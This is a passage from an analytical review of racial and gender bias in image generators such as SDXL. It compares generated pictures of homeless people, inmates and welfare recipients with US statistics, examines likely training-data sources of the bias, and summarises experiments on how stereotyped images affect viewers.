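A refusal isn't always final. Datta and colleagues sent each request to each system five times. In tests that combined a race with a sexual orientation, GPT sometimes refused a request and then carried it out on another try. Even after five tries, it had refused 17 to 30 percent of these requests, depending on which set of faces the team used, while Gemini refused almost none. An auditor who retries refused requests would therefore get a different sample from the same system than one who tries only once.

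### Auditing systems that change

Researchers can download SDXL and rerun an audit on the same model years later, but a company can change a commercial system's model, rewriting step or filters at any time without telling anyone. Balestri says his results apply to the versions available on 28 January 2026 and calls for continuous auditing. Park and colleagues tested GPT Image 2 in a study from August 2026, and OpenAI released its successor, ChatGPT Images 2.5, the following month.

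Even when a company announces a new version, it is hard to say what changed. Alvero and colleagues point out that releases differ in training data, tuning, filters and design all at once. Their results also show that a trend can depend on the measure, so an audit that used only software could report progress that people don't see. They compared the attractiveness of generated faces with that of real photographs. According to automated measures, Midjourney's advantage over the photographs shrank from v6 to v8, but according to human raters, it grew from about 1 point to 1.6 on a seven-point scale.

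The measuring tools can change too. Maurya and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to classify skin tone, and Mucher and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify race. An update to either model could change the results for the same pictures. Researchers can check for this by measuring the old pictures again alongside the new ones and seeing whether the old pictures' scores have changed. Balestri has published the images needed to do this, as have Maurya and colleagues.

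An auditor could use an open model as a second check by running the same prompts every few months in SDXL and in a commercial system. A shift in the commercial results alone would point to a change made by the company. The auditor would also need to record the date, the exact model name, the number of refusals and whether the pictures came from the app or the developer interface. The first round could use the eight prompts about crime, homelessness and welfare that Ding and colleagues used, plus "a person" as a baseline. At 100 pictures per prompt, that would take 900 pictures, less than a third of the number Balestri generated.

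## How the images compare with the real populations

A model that draws 96 percent of homeless people as men is exaggerating only if the real share is lower. Ding and colleagues did not compare their SDXL pictures with official statistics. Bloomberg and The Washington Post made such comparisons, but both used figures that seem to have counted Hispanic people as white. Better US figures show that SDXL leaves out most homeless women and a much smaller number of female prisoners. It probably also exaggerates how many people have dark skin, though this is harder to establish.

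### Women in the pictures and in the counts

A simple way to measure the gap is to divide a group's share of the pictures by its share of the real population:

representation ratio = share of pictures / share of population

A ratio of 1 means the two shares match, and a ratio below 1 means the images show too few people from the group.

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) publishes a count of people who are homeless on one night each January, whether in shelters or in places such as streets, parks and cars. *The 2024 Annual Homelessness Assessment Report (AHAR) to Congress* (de Sousa and Henry, 2024) put the total at 771,480, of whom 302,660 (39.2 percent) were women or girls. CLIP labelled 4.17 percent of SDXL's pictures of "a homeless person" as women, about a ninth (0.11) of the share of women and girls in HUD's count.

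Some of these women are in family shelters, and a user who types "a homeless person" may be thinking of someone alone on the street. Women make up a smaller share of that group, at 28.9 percent of people who sleep outside shelters and are not part of a family with children. The ratio against this figure is 0.14, so women are underrepresented in the images on either reading of the prompt.

| Prompt | Women in SDXL's pictures | Real group | Women in real group | Ratio |
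|---|---|---|---|---|
| A homeless person | 4.2% | All homeless people, 2024 | 39.2% | 0.11 |
| A homeless person | 4.2% | Unsheltered people outside families, 2024 | 28.9% | 0.14 |
| An inmate | 4.0% | State and federal prisoners, 2023 | 7.3% | 0.54 |
| A prisoner | 5.2% | State and federal prisoners, 2023 | 7.3% | 0.72 |
| A convict | 2.5% | Prisoners sentenced to more than a year, 2023 | 7.1% | 0.36 |
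| A felon | 2.4% | Prisoners sentenced to more than a year, 2023 | 7.1% | 0.33 |

Labelling errors are unlikely to explain the result for homeless people. In a set of 1,000 pictures, CLIP would have to have mislabelled about 247 of 289 women as men. DeepFace did make errors on that scale with dark-skinned women in the test by Owens and colleagues. But SDXL's refugees have almost exactly the same average skin tone as its homeless people, and CLIP labelled 28 percent of the refugees as women, so it could evidently recognise dark-skinned women in this model's pictures.

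Someone who asked SDXL for four pictures of a homeless person would get no women 84 percent of the time. If women appeared at their real share of the homeless population, this would happen 14 percent of the time.

The 2024 count is the latest that can be used for this comparison, because HUD's 2025 report, released in May 2026, has no figures on gender, according to LAist's *Homelessness is down in California and across the country*. The National Alliance to End Homelessness' *Long-Awaited Federal Data Shows the First Overall Reduction in Homelessness Since 2016* (2026) reports an 11.3 percent drop among homeless families, where women and girls are the majority. If women and girls made up the same shares of homeless people inside and outside families as in 2024, they were about 38 or 39 percent of all homeless people in 2025. The missing data therefore probably make little difference to the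 ratio so far, but they will matter more each year that HUD leaves gender out.

The gap between the share of women in the pictures and in the real population is much smaller for prisoners than for homeless people. *Prisoners in 2023* (Mueller and Kluckow, 2025), a US Bureau of Justice Statistics report, lists 91,144 women among the 1,254,224 people in state and federal prisons, or 73 per 1,000. SDXL drew women in about 40 of every 1,000 pictures of inmates. For homeless people, it drew women in 42 of every 1,000 pictures, compared with 392 per 1,000 people in HUD's count.

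For the prompt "a prisoner", sampling error alone would rarely produce a gap as large as the one observed, but labelling errors might. CLIP would only have to mislabel 21 of 73 women as men to produce a gap that large.

The size of the gap also depends on which place the images are compared with. Women made up 15 percent of prisoners in Idaho and 3 percent in Massachusetts. In California they made up 4.0 percent, almost exactly their share of the inmates in SDXL's images. The images would therefore not overrepresent men when compared with a country whose prisons held a similar share of women. The choice of country matters less for "felon" and "welfare recipient", which are mainly American terms.

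"Inmate" also covers people in local jails, most of whom the prison count leaves out. The count does include about 44,000 people who, like many people in jail, have a sentence of a year or less or no sentence at all, and 12 percent of them are women. If jails hold a similar share of women, SDXL under-represents female inmates more than the table suggests.

The comparison for "a felon" is the weakest because it relies on a count of prisoners. Mueller and Kluckow say people sentenced to more than a year usually have a felony conviction, but a prison count leaves out felons who received probation or have been released. If courts are more likely to imprison men than women for felonies, women's share of all felons is higher than 7 percent, and the true ratio is below 0.33.

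For "a welfare recipient", CLIP labelled 56 percent of the pictures as women. Whether this over- or under-represents women depends on which programmes count as welfare. Food assistance covers whole households, including boys and retired men, while cash assistance for families (TANF) goes mostly to mothers and their children. If women made up half of recipients, SDXL would slightly over-represent them, with a ratio of 1.12. Even if every recipient were a woman, the ratio would be 0.56, about the same as for inmates, and the pictures would under-represent women far less than those of homeless people do.

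### Bloomberg's prison figure

Bloomberg's reporters contrasted their AI-generated images of inmates, most of whom had darker skin, with a claim that people of colour make up less than half of the US prison population. A reposted copy of their article, *Generative AI Takes Stereotypes and Bias From Bad to Worse*, attributes that figure to the Federal Bureau of Prisons.

The Bureau runs only the federal system, which held 12 percent of US prisoners in 2023, and the rest were under state authority. Mueller and Kluckow report that across both systems, 33 percent of sentenced prisoners were Black, 31 percent white and 23 percent Hispanic, with Hispanic people excluded from the Black and white figures. Black, Hispanic, Native American and Asian prisoners together made up 59 percent. Another 11 percent were of two or more races or of races that the table does not list. People of colour were therefore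 a majority of prisoners, between 59 and 69 percent. The white share was also 31 percent in 2021 and 2022, so a change over time can't explain the difference.

The error most likely came from counting Hispanic people as white. If all of them are moved into the white category, its share rises to 54 percent, leaving 46 percent for everyone else, which is "less than half". These figures include state prisons, so the error need not have come from leaving those prisons out.

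The correction makes the gap Bloomberg reported much smaller. If 83 percent of the generated inmates have darker skin and at most 50 percent of real ones do, the representation ratio is at least 1.66. With the corrected shares, it is between 1.2 and 1.4. This range assumes that every person of colour, and no white person, falls into the three darker Fitzpatrick types. Many Hispanic people have light skin, so the real share of prisoners with darker skin could be well below 59 percent. Bloomberg may still be right that the model exaggerates, but the figure in the article does not establish it.

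The article also suggests that the five-to-one ratio of darker to lighter inmates may reflect the fact that Black Americans are in state prisons at nearly five times the rate of white Americans. This confuses a rate with a head count. The number of prisoners in a group depends on the group's size as well as its rate:

Black prisoners / white prisoners = (Black rate / white rate) × (Black population / white population)

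Mueller and Kluckow give imprisonment rates of 929 per 100,000 Black residents and 190 per 100,000 white residents, a ratio of 4.9. But the United States has only about 0.22 Black residents for every non-Hispanic white one, so its prisons hold about 1.07 Black inmates for every white one. Images that matched the prison population would therefore show about as many Black inmates as white ones. A model that drew five Black inmates for every white one would reflect the difference in imprisonment rates but overstate the Black share of prisoners.

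### The Post's food stamp figure

The Washington Post compared SDXL's pictures of people "at social services", who were all non-white, with a survey in which 63 percent of food stamp recipients were white. Food stamps are now called the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger organisation, reports a much lower white share, using US Department of Agriculture (USDA) figures for fiscal year 2024. White people made up a little over 35 percent of recipients, Black people nearly 25 percent and Hispanic people nearly 17 percent, with race unknown for another 17 percent.

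Two choices can account for most of the difference. The USDA figures list Hispanic people separately, and they keep people of unknown race in the total. If all the Hispanic recipients count as white and the unknowns drop out, the white share becomes

(35 + 17) / (100 − 17) = 63 percent

The match with the Post's figure is partly coincidence, since the sources and years differ and not all Hispanic people call themselves white. It still shows that both figures can describe much the same population.

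The Post's figure is too high for comparison with pictures that a viewer would call non-white. Non-Hispanic white people make up between 35 percent of recipients, if none of the unknowns belong to that group, and 52 percent, if all of them do, so the Post overstated their share by 11 to 28 percentage points. It was still right that SDXL's pictures left out a large group, because they contained no white people.

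The USDA figures are approximate as well. FRAC took them from a report published in May 2026. Ward and Monkovic (2026) replaced that report in August with a new edition of *Characteristics of Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Households*, which corrected the weights used in the estimates. Its tables on race classify each household by its head, which would hide the racial mix within some families. SNAP is a rough proxy for welfare in the narrow sense of cash assistance, because only 3 percent of SNAP households also receive TANF cash.

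### Why a skin tone is not a percentage

HUD's homelessness figures also depend on who counts as white. White people made up 38.3 percent of the 2024 count, or 31.7 percent excluding those who also identified as Hispanic. The Congressional Research Service's *Homelessness* (2025) explains that HUD asked about Hispanic ethnicity separately until 2023 and then added it to the list of races. The Black share fell from 37 to 32 percent in the same year, and de Sousa and Henry warn that the new categories may partly explain the drop. An auditor who compared the same pictures with both counts could report different amounts of bias.

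Skin tone in the images is also hard to compare with the real populations, because prison and homelessness counts record race but not skin tone. SDXL's images of inmates average 7.95 on the Monk scale, and comparing that figure with a prison population that is 33 percent Black would require the average skin tone of each racial group.

A rough calculation is still possible with an assumption about those averages. It compares the real difference in skin tone between a group and the public with the difference between that group and ordinary workers in SDXL's images. Because the calculation uses differences, shadows that darken every face equally cancel out.

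Black people make up 33 percent of prisoners and about 13 percent of the public, a difference of 20 percentage points. For Hispanic people and everyone else who isn't white, the combined difference is about 7 points. Suppose that Black Americans are on average five Monk steps darker than white Americans, and that the other groups are two steps darker. Prisoners would then be darker than the public by

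0.20 × 5 + 0.07 × 2 = 1.1 steps

Under the same assumption, the figure is 1.0 step for all homeless people and 0.6 for those sleeping outside shelters, 43 percent of whom are white and not Hispanic. SDXL depicts inmates as 1.8 steps darker and homeless people as 2.1 steps darker than the average for its 28 prompts outside the criminal and marginalized groups.

By these figures, SDXL appears to exaggerate dark skin in both groups, and more so for homeless people. The five steps are only a guess, but a different guess would not easily remove the gap. If the other groups stayed at two steps, Black Americans would have to average more than eight steps darker than white Americans for the prison population's racial makeup to explain the skin tones of SDXL's inmates, and the largest possible difference on the Monk scale is nine.

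The comparison with workers is a bigger weakness. If SDXL gives doctors and bankers lighter skin than Americans really have, part of the gap comes from how it depicts those workers rather than inmates. Even if the baseline were images of "a person", they would need to be checked against the skin tones of real people.

SDXL gave homeless people darker skin on average than prisoners, although the two populations have about the same share of Black people. The share is lower, at 23 percent, among homeless people sleeping outside shelters.

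### Children, families and people out of sight

A portrait of one adult leaves out many of the people in these statistics. Nearly 150,000 children were homeless on the night of HUD's 2024 count, 19 percent of the total. About a third of all homeless people were in families with children. USAFacts' *How many homeless people are in the US?* (2026) reports that the largest group in the 2025 count was white adults aged 35 to 44. They look very different from SDXL's typical homeless person.

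Children are an even larger share of people on food assistance, making up 39 percent of SNAP participants in fiscal year 2023, according to FRAC (2025). The following year, 79 percent of SNAP households included a child, someone aged 60 or over, or a person with a disability. A picture of one healthy working-age adult would leave out the reason many of these households qualify for help.

The published results for SDXL don't include ages, so the number of children in the pictures is unknown. The prompts make pictures of families less likely, since "a homeless person" describes one person. A fairer test would add prompts such as "a homeless family" and "people receiving food assistance" and count the children in the pictures.

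Leaving children out of the comparison hardly changes the finding on gender. If half of homeless children are girls, women make up about 37 percent of homeless adults, still nearly nine times their share of SDXL's pictures.

Official counts of homeless people are also incomplete. HUD excludes people staying temporarily with friends or relatives, and USAFacts notes that counters can miss people who sleep in cars, move between motels or deliberately hide. A model's images could match the official figures and still leave these people out.

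### Is accuracy the right standard?

Whether a model ought to match official figures is a different question from whether it exaggerates, and for prisoners the answer is disputed.

Prison statistics depend on who commits crimes, but also on whom the police arrest, whom the courts convict and how long the sentences are. Bloomberg's article attributes the high imprisonment rate of Black Americans partly to racial bias in policing and sentencing. If that is right, a model that drew a third of its inmates as Black would match the prison population but also reproduce the effects of that bias. The same pictures would be less accurate for "a criminal", because many people who break the law never go to prison.

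There is also a good argument for making the images match the real prison population. If a model drew inmates to match the US public instead, about 13 percent of them would be Black. A textbook illustrated with those pictures would hide the fact that Black adults are imprisoned at five times the rate of white adults, and people who object to that disparity have a strong reason to want it shown.

Whether pictures should resemble the real population depends largely on what they are for. A set of pictures illustrating who is in prison should resemble the prison population, preferably with some explanation of how its makeup came about. A single picture for an article about parole rules can't resemble a population, and nothing in the topic calls for a Black face. An image generator usually lacks information about which of these the user wants.

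Keeping the images accurate would also require frequent updates. The number of Black prisoners fell by 26 percent between 2013 and 2023, and their share of the prison population fell from 35 to 33 percent. A developer would have to decide which year and which state or country to match.

The dispute matters less in practice for homelessness, because making SDXL's pictures more accurate and making them fairer would mostly require the same changes. The model would have to draw many more women, and probably more people with light skin. HUD's count also reflects injustice, though, and de Sousa and Henry list systemic racism among the likely causes of the record total in 2024.

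## Where the associations come from

The people in SDXL's images of the homeless and inmates differ demographically from those in official counts, so the model must have learned these associations from another source, probably its training images and captions. There is good statistical evidence that the gender bias comes from this data, but less evidence that the racial bias does. News outlets have often overrepresented Black people among the poor, and sometimes among criminals, and one large training dataset pairs crime words with Black and Middle Eastern faces unusually often. But nobody has traced the skin tone of a generated felon to particular training images.

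### Who appeared in the news

In *Race and Poverty in America*, Gilens (1996) examined all 182 stories about poverty that Time, Newsweek and U.S. News & World Report published from 1988 to 1992. Of the 560 poor people in the pictures whose race he could determine, 62 percent were Black. That was about 2.1 times the Black share of poor Americans at the time, which was 29 percent. A second coder checked a quarter of the pictures and agreed almost perfectly, so labelling errors are unlikely to explain the gap.

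This pattern appears to have started in 1965, when the Black share of poor people in news pictures jumped to 49 percent from 27 percent the year before, according to Nieman Reports' *Media’s Role in Changing the Face of Poverty*, which draws on Gilens's research. The real share was about 30 percent. *Pre- and Post-Welfare Reform Media Portrayals of Poverty in the United States* (van Doorn, 2015) found that from 1992 to 2010 the same three magazines still over-represented Black people among the poor, especially in stories about welfare, and under-represented Hispanic people. In Demos' *7 Questions Professor Martin Gilens*, Gilens says the over-representation of Black people stayed at about the level he had found for earlier decades.

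SDXL's faces for "a welfare recipient" were much lighter on average than its faces for "a homeless person". This is hard to reconcile with the idea that image generators learned to draw poor people as Black from American news photographs, since a model that had learned this from news magazines should have produced some of its darkest faces for "a welfare recipient". One possible reason is that a generator learns from captions rather than from the stories around them. A magazine may print a woman's photograph beside an article on welfare with a caption that gives only her name and city.

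Charities and news agencies also publish many pictures of poverty in Africa and Asia. A model trained on those could link the word "poor" with dark skin even if its data included no American magazines. This would fit the results of Bianchi and colleagues, who asked for an African man's mansion and got pictures of huts.

Crime coverage has been less consistent. *Overrepresentation and Underrepresentation of African Americans and Latinos as Lawbreakers* (Dixon and Linz, 2000) compared the suspects and offenders shown in a sample of 116 local news programmes in Los Angeles in 1995 and 1996 with local arrest records.

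| Group | Share of arrests | Share of offenders on TV | Share of felony arrests | Share of felons on TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 21% | 37% | 25% | 44% |
| Latino | 47% | 29% | 47% | 34% |
| White | 28% | 21% | 23% | 18% |

Dixon and Linz acknowledge that discrimination may affect who gets arrested. If the police arrested Black people too readily, the Black share of actual offenders was below 21 percent, and the news exaggerated it even more than the table shows.

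A later study by Dixon and Charlotte Williams found that national television news instead under-represented Black people as violent offenders. According to the University of Illinois, Black people made up 19 percent of violent offenders in network and cable news but 39 percent of those arrested for violent crimes. Latinos and Muslims were over-represented. A model trained on national news might therefore draw too few Black criminals, so it matters which outlets' pictures are in the training data.

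Police departments also post crime stories online. Stanford Law School's *How Social Media Posts Shape Our Perceptions About Crime* reports that Black suspects appeared in 32 percent of the police Facebook posts that mentioned a suspect's race from 2010 to 2019, while Black people made up 20 percent of arrestees. Stanford HAI's *Police Facebook Posts Disproportionately Highlight Crimes Involving Black Suspects, Study Finds* reports a larger gap in what users saw, 25 percentage points relative to local arrest rates. This research analysed written descriptions, but image generators are trained on captioned pictures.

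### Mugshots as training pictures

Mugshots could teach a model what "a criminal" looks like because they show one face from the front, in even light, and websites often publish them captioned with the person's alleged offence. Keegan (2023), in *Special Database 18*, reports that 31 US states treat mugshots as public records to some degree. Some websites post them and demand payment to take them down.

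Tucker (2024), in *Interoperable and Standardized Algorithmic Images*, argues that image generators are bringing back the imagery of mugshots. He writes that since the time of Galton and the French police official Alphonse Bertillon, mugshots have had a fixed format so that anyone can compare them with any other face. That format later made them convenient for developers of facial recognition. Tucker finds it alarming that the prompt "a mugshot" now produces pictures with the same biases as mugshot databases. He opposes banning the prompt because a ban would leave the training data unchanged.

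Mugshots could also explain why a classifier labeled the median faces of SDXL's prisoners and felons as angry, since few people smile for a booking photograph. The argument depends on how many mugshots the training data contain and how many of the people in them are Black, and without those numbers it remains a plausible hypothesis. Films and stock photographs of actors in orange jumpsuits could have had the same effect.

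Keegan examined a collection of mugshots that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave to researchers for decades. It holds 3,248 photographs of 1,573 people, of whom only 78 were labelled female and 175 were minors. NIST supplied it only on request, so it is an unlikely source for a dataset gathered from the open web, but other mugshot collections may share its problems. The FBI told NIST that everyone in the collection had a "criminal record", but Keegan could not establish whether they had all been convicted or some had only been arrested. Sarah Lageson, a criminologist he interviewed, says a mugshot basically reflects whom a police officer decided to arrest. A model that learned the word "felon" from mugshots would therefore have learned it partly from photographs of people who were never convicted of anything.

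### Crime labels in CLIP

Stable Diffusion's text encoders come from CLIP models, which learned from a separate set of captioned web pictures. If CLIP associates crime with certain faces, the encoder might carry that association into the generated pictures. The main tests of this involve classification rather than generation, with the model picking the label that best fits a photograph.

OpenAI first described a test of how CLIP labels faces in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced the model. *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) gives the details. The test used 10,000 portraits from FairFace, a collection of faces labelled by race, gender and age. CLIP could choose from 14 labels that combined a race with a gender, three about crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person") and four for animals.

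CLIP gave a crime label to 16.5 percent of the men and 9.8 percent of the women. By race, the share was highest for white faces (24.9 percent), followed by Indian (24.4), Middle Eastern (19.7), Black (16.4) and Latino faces (10.8), and it was below 5 percent for East and Southeast Asian faces. Black faces received animal labels most often, at 14.4 percent, compared with 5.5 percent for white faces.

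The result for white faces does not fit the stereotype, and the choice of labels may explain it. People seldom caption a photograph of a white man "a white man", because they treat whiteness as the default. That label may therefore have matched white faces less strongly than "criminal" did, while "a Black man" was a strong match for Black faces and scored above "criminal". Agarwal and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they did show that the available labels affect the results. When they added the label "child", the share of 10- to 19-year-olds given a crime or animal label fell from 29.5 to 14.7 percent.

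In *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane, with Prabhu and other colleagues, left out the race labels and tested whether more training data made the problem worse. They compared LAION-400M, which has 400 million captioned pictures, with the English part of LAION-5B, which has about 2 billion. The share of captions flagged by a hate-speech detector was nearly 12 percent higher in the larger set. In the one CLIP design they tested, training on the larger set made the label "criminal" about five times as common for Black men's faces.

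*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with several model designs. The 597 people photographed had neutral expressions and wore identical grey T-shirts, which rules out clothing as an explanation. The model classified each photograph as "human being" or as one of the three crime labels or four animal labels. The table shows how often it labelled men "criminal" after training on each dataset. The first two designs are small, and ViT-L-14 is about three times their size.

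| Design | Black men, 400M → 2B | Latino men, 400M → 2B | White men, 400M → 2B | Asian men, 400M → 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 89% → 49% | 84% → 38% | 63% → 27% | 42% → 10% |
| ViT-B-32 | 99% → 80% | 98% → 51% | 89% → 33% | 89% → 10% |
| ViT-L-14 | 12% → 77% | 2% → 71% | 8% → 61% | 0% → 29% |

With more data, the large model classified far more men as criminals and the small models classified fewer, so the 2023 result does not hold for all models. In every row, Black men received the label most often. In ViT-B-32, the gap between Black and white men grew from 10 to 46 percentage points, even though both groups received the label less often.

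These percentages depend heavily on the set-up. The only harmless label was "human being", which hardly anyone would use to caption a portrait, so the model may have labelled a face "criminal" because no other option fit better. Birhane and colleagues say that other labels or another sentence template could reverse some results. LAION's curators also accepted looser matches between picture and caption for the larger dataset, so the datasets differed in more than size.

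Stable Diffusion uses only the half of CLIP that processes text, and the bias in these tests could come partly from the half that processes pictures. A generator can also be biased without a biased text encoder. Even if the encoder represented "felon" with no racial association, the denoising network could learn one from the faces that accompanied the word in its own training pictures. The encoder may matter more for rare words, since a model trained on few pictures captioned "convict" might rely on pictures captioned with words that have a similar encoding.

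*Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) reports that Stable Diffusion models with a CLIP text encoder had learned the human tendency to judge character from a face. In SDXL-Turbo, a faster variant of SDXL, this tendency overlapped with racial bias. These findings are consistent with bias passing through the encoder, but the generators were also trained on their own sets of web images and could have learned the bias from those.

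### Crime words in LAION captions

The most direct evidence on training pictures comes from LAION-400M. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to find nearly 200 million people in its pictures and to label their perceived gender and race. They then picked out every picture whose caption contained one of 63 crime-related words and calculated

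change = (share in crime-captioned pictures − share in whole dataset) / share in whole dataset

Compared with the whole dataset, the crime-captioned pictures had a 57 percent higher share of men, a 51 percent higher share of Black people and about three times the share of Middle Eastern people (206 percent higher). The shares of white and East Asian people were each 22 percent lower.

The race labels are about as reliable as human judgement allows. The classifier's average agreement with two human raters (kappa 0.638) was almost as high as the raters' agreement with each other (0.654). It might still use context, as it sometimes used clothing to label gender. If it learned to associate war scenes with Middle Eastern people, the 206 percent figure would be somewhat too high.

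These figures show a racial association in the data, but they also leave a puzzle. The dataset as a whole contains about four times as many people labelled white as Black. In the crime-captioned pictures, the ratio should therefore be roughly

4 × 0.78 / 1.51 = 2.1

That is still about two white people for every Black person, whereas AlDahoul and colleagues' classifier labelled most of SDXL's "criminal" faces Black. If the association comes from the captions, something must have strengthened it between the captions and the generated images.

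Part of the explanation may be that the 63 words form too broad a category. A picture captioned with "murder" may show the victim, a detective or an actor, and pictures captioned with "criminal" or "felon" could have a quite different racial mix. The company also trained SDXL on an internal dataset that outsiders cannot search.

Captions that name a person's race may also affect what the model learns. If captions often include "Black" or "white", the model can associate the face with that word instead of with "criminal". A prompt such as "a criminal" is most like the captions that don't mention race, and the pictures with those captions may show a different mix of people. An auditor could check this by comparing generated faces with only those training pictures. According to Wan and colleagues, Seshadri and others compared generated and training pictures in a similar way for gender.

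The evidence from LAION on poverty is slight. Girrbach and colleagues had an AI model describe each person in the dataset and looked for topics that came up unusually often for one group. "Poverty/hunger" was among the main themes for Black women and for no other group, although most of the poor people that generators draw are men. The team condensed each group's top 20 topics by hand into five themes, so they could have left out weaker links.

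### From captions to generated pictures

Girrbach and colleagues also tested whether the gender skew in the data predicts the gender skew in the models. They took more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and calculated the share of women in the LAION pictures captioned with each word. They then generated 100 pictures per word with Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 and calculated the share of women again. In a linear fit, the share of women in the LAION pictures explained 64 percent of the variance in the share in the generated pictures for v1.1 and 63 percent for v1.4.

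The correlation is strong evidence that gender bias comes largely from the data. The models were trained on parts of LAION-5B, not on LAION-400M, but that mismatch would more likely weaken the correlation than create it. The remaining third or so of the bias could come from indirect links between words, the training process or measurement error. The correlation can't show whether the bias entered through the text encoder or the denoising network, because both learned from web pictures with a similar skew.

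The team tried the same analysis for race but got no clear answer, because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who weren't white. So there is good evidence linking the captions to SDXL's depiction of inmates as male, but the link to their skin color is only an extrapolation.

Ding and colleagues cite research by Maluleke and others in which a balanced set of training pictures corrected a demographic skew in the output. Since the researchers changed the data and the output changed too, this is causal evidence that the racial mix of the training pictures matters overall, but it doesn't explain why one word brings up darker faces than another.

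### How guidance could turn a minority into a majority

Classifier-free guidance exaggerates whatever sets a prompt's pictures apart, so it might account for some of the gap between LAION and the generated faces. In an idealised case where race is the only thing that differs, the formula implies that

guided share ∝ share with prompt × (share with prompt / share without prompt)^w

Suppose that a model without guidance draws one Black person for every four white people in general, and one for every two when the prompt is "a criminal". The word doubles the odds of a Black face, and each unit of w doubles them again. At w = 1, the criminals would be evenly split. At w = 7, the setting that Ding and colleagues used, there would be 64 Black faces for every white one, even though most faces in the model's training images were white.

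Guidance in real generators can't be that strong. If it were, almost every role that leans towards one gender would come out entirely male or female, but 72 percent of SDXL's business executives were men. The calculation still shows that a generator could draw mostly Black criminals even if most of the people in its crime-captioned training pictures were white. Guidance should also reduce the variety of images within each prompt. Wilson and colleagues found less variety in SDXL, but they did not vary the guidance, and the change has other possible causes.

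Guidance is the easiest of these explanations to test, because the test requires no model training. A researcher could run the prompts "a felon" and "a person" from the same 500 sets of starting noise at several guidance settings, and measure the skin tones in the resulting images. If guidance strengthens the association, the gap between the two prompts should widen as the guidance scale w rises. Images made with little guidance are often blurry or malformed, so human raters would need to check that skin tone can still be measured reliably in them.

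### Experiments that could settle the cause

Some of the remaining questions could be answered by searching existing data more closely. Researchers can request Girrbach and colleagues' labels and count separately who appears with "felon", "inmate", "homeless" and "welfare". LAION also records the web address of every picture, so they could work out what share of the "criminal" pictures comes from newspapers, mugshot sites or stock photo agencies. If almost none came from mugshot sites, Tucker's explanation would be doubtful, at least for models trained on LAION.

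A search can't prove that those pictures caused the faces. For that, someone would have to train the same generator several times and change one thing each time:

- In the first version, the pictures and captions stay as they are.
- In the second, the crime words move between captions until they accompany each racial group equally often. The pictures themselves don't change.
- The third keeps the original captions but uses a text encoder trained on data without the association.
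- The fourth combines the altered captions with the new encoder.

If the prompt "a felon" produced lighter faces in the second version, the captions would be a cause of the association. If it did so only in the third, the association would come mainly through the encoder. If the faces were still darker in the fourth, indirect links would have to be the cause, such as a word like "prison" that still accompanies Black faces and often appears near "felon". The researchers would need to train each version more than once with different random starting weights, because two training runs on identical data can differ.

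Training a model the size of SDXL four or more times would be expensive, but a much smaller model would be enough if it also showed the bias. Retraining only the last stage of an existing model with altered captions would cost even less. That would show whether new captions can remove an association, but something other than the captions could still have caused it originally.

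## What experiments show about effects on viewers and on the people depicted

If a generator draws felons mostly as dark-skinned men, its pictures could make viewers harsher towards people with criminal records, or more suspicious of dark-skinned men who have none. The pictures could also hurt the people they portray. Nobody appears to have tested either effect with generated images of felons, inmates, homeless people or welfare recipients. The closest experiments used statistics or other kinds of faces. Some found that racial cues reduced support for welfare or for milder punishment, but the punishment results have not held up consistently.

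### The welfare recipient people imagine

Brown-Iannuzzi, Payne and colleagues (2017), in *The Relationship Between Mental Representations of Welfare Recipients and Attitudes Toward Welfare*, made a composite portrait out of people's expectations. The Association for Psychological Science's *Image of ‘Typical’ Welfare Recipient Linked With Racial Stereotypes* explains the method. The team blended a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman into one base face, then used a filter to distort it into 800 different versions. Participants looked at 400 pairs of these faces and chose the one in each pair that looked more like a welfare recipient. In outline, averaging the choices gives

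composite = base face + average distortion in the chosen faces

Distortions that didn't influence people's choices cancel out. If people kept choosing faces with darker skin, the composite comes out darker, even though the instructions never mentioned race.

Other participants, who didn't know what either face represented, then rated this composite and a second one that stood for people who don't receive welfare. They saw the welfare recipient's face as more African American, lazier, less competent and more hostile.

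In the last experiment, 229 participants saw both faces and believed the images were composites of real welfare applicants. They were less willing to give food stamps or cash assistance to the person in the recipient image. This is the most direct evidence that a stereotyped face can reduce support for the person shown, though no real applicant's benefits were at stake.

The experiment can't show how much of the difference was due to race, because the recipient face also looked less happy and less attractive. Participants had also heard that some applicants turned out to be "irresponsible", which may have encouraged them to see one face as a good applicant and the other as a bad one. An experiment using two faces that differed only in skin tone would separate the effect of race from the effects of expression and attractiveness.

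Cone (2020) also raises a statistical objection to studies of this design in *Type I Error Is Inflated in the Two-Phase Reverse Correlation Procedure*. Everyone in the second phase rates the same two images, each an average of chosen faces. Even if the people choosing faces had no shared idea of a welfare recipient, the two images would differ slightly by chance, and a few hundred raters could agree on that difference. The objection is weaker here because two separate groups of participants made very similar choices.

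The public's mental image of welfare recipients may be more stereotyped than SDXL's. In the audit by Ding and colleagues, SDXL's welfare recipients had close to average skin tone, so a typical SDXL picture of one might do little to strengthen the stereotype. That is only a guess, since the audit and the study of the public's mental image measured faces differently.

### Beliefs about race and support for welfare

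In *Race and Redistribution in the United States*, Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2022) isolated the effect of race more cleanly by using numbers instead of faces. They ran two online experiments in 2021 with 9,775 participants in total. Some read that a relatively low share of welfare recipients were Black, and others read a higher figure. Both figures were true because each covered only recipients born in particular months and years, which participants knew. Participants then decided whether to donate to organisations that work to raise or cut welfare spending.

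Not everyone believes a figure they read, so the team divided the difference in donations by the difference in beliefs:

effect per point = (donation rate in high group − donation rate in low group) / (average belief in high group − average belief in low group)

In the first experiment, each one-point increase in the percentage of welfare recipients that white participants believed were Black raised the proportion who gave to the anti-welfare organisation by 0.7 percentage points. In the second, the same increase lowered the proportion who gave to the pro-welfare organisation by 0.1 points.

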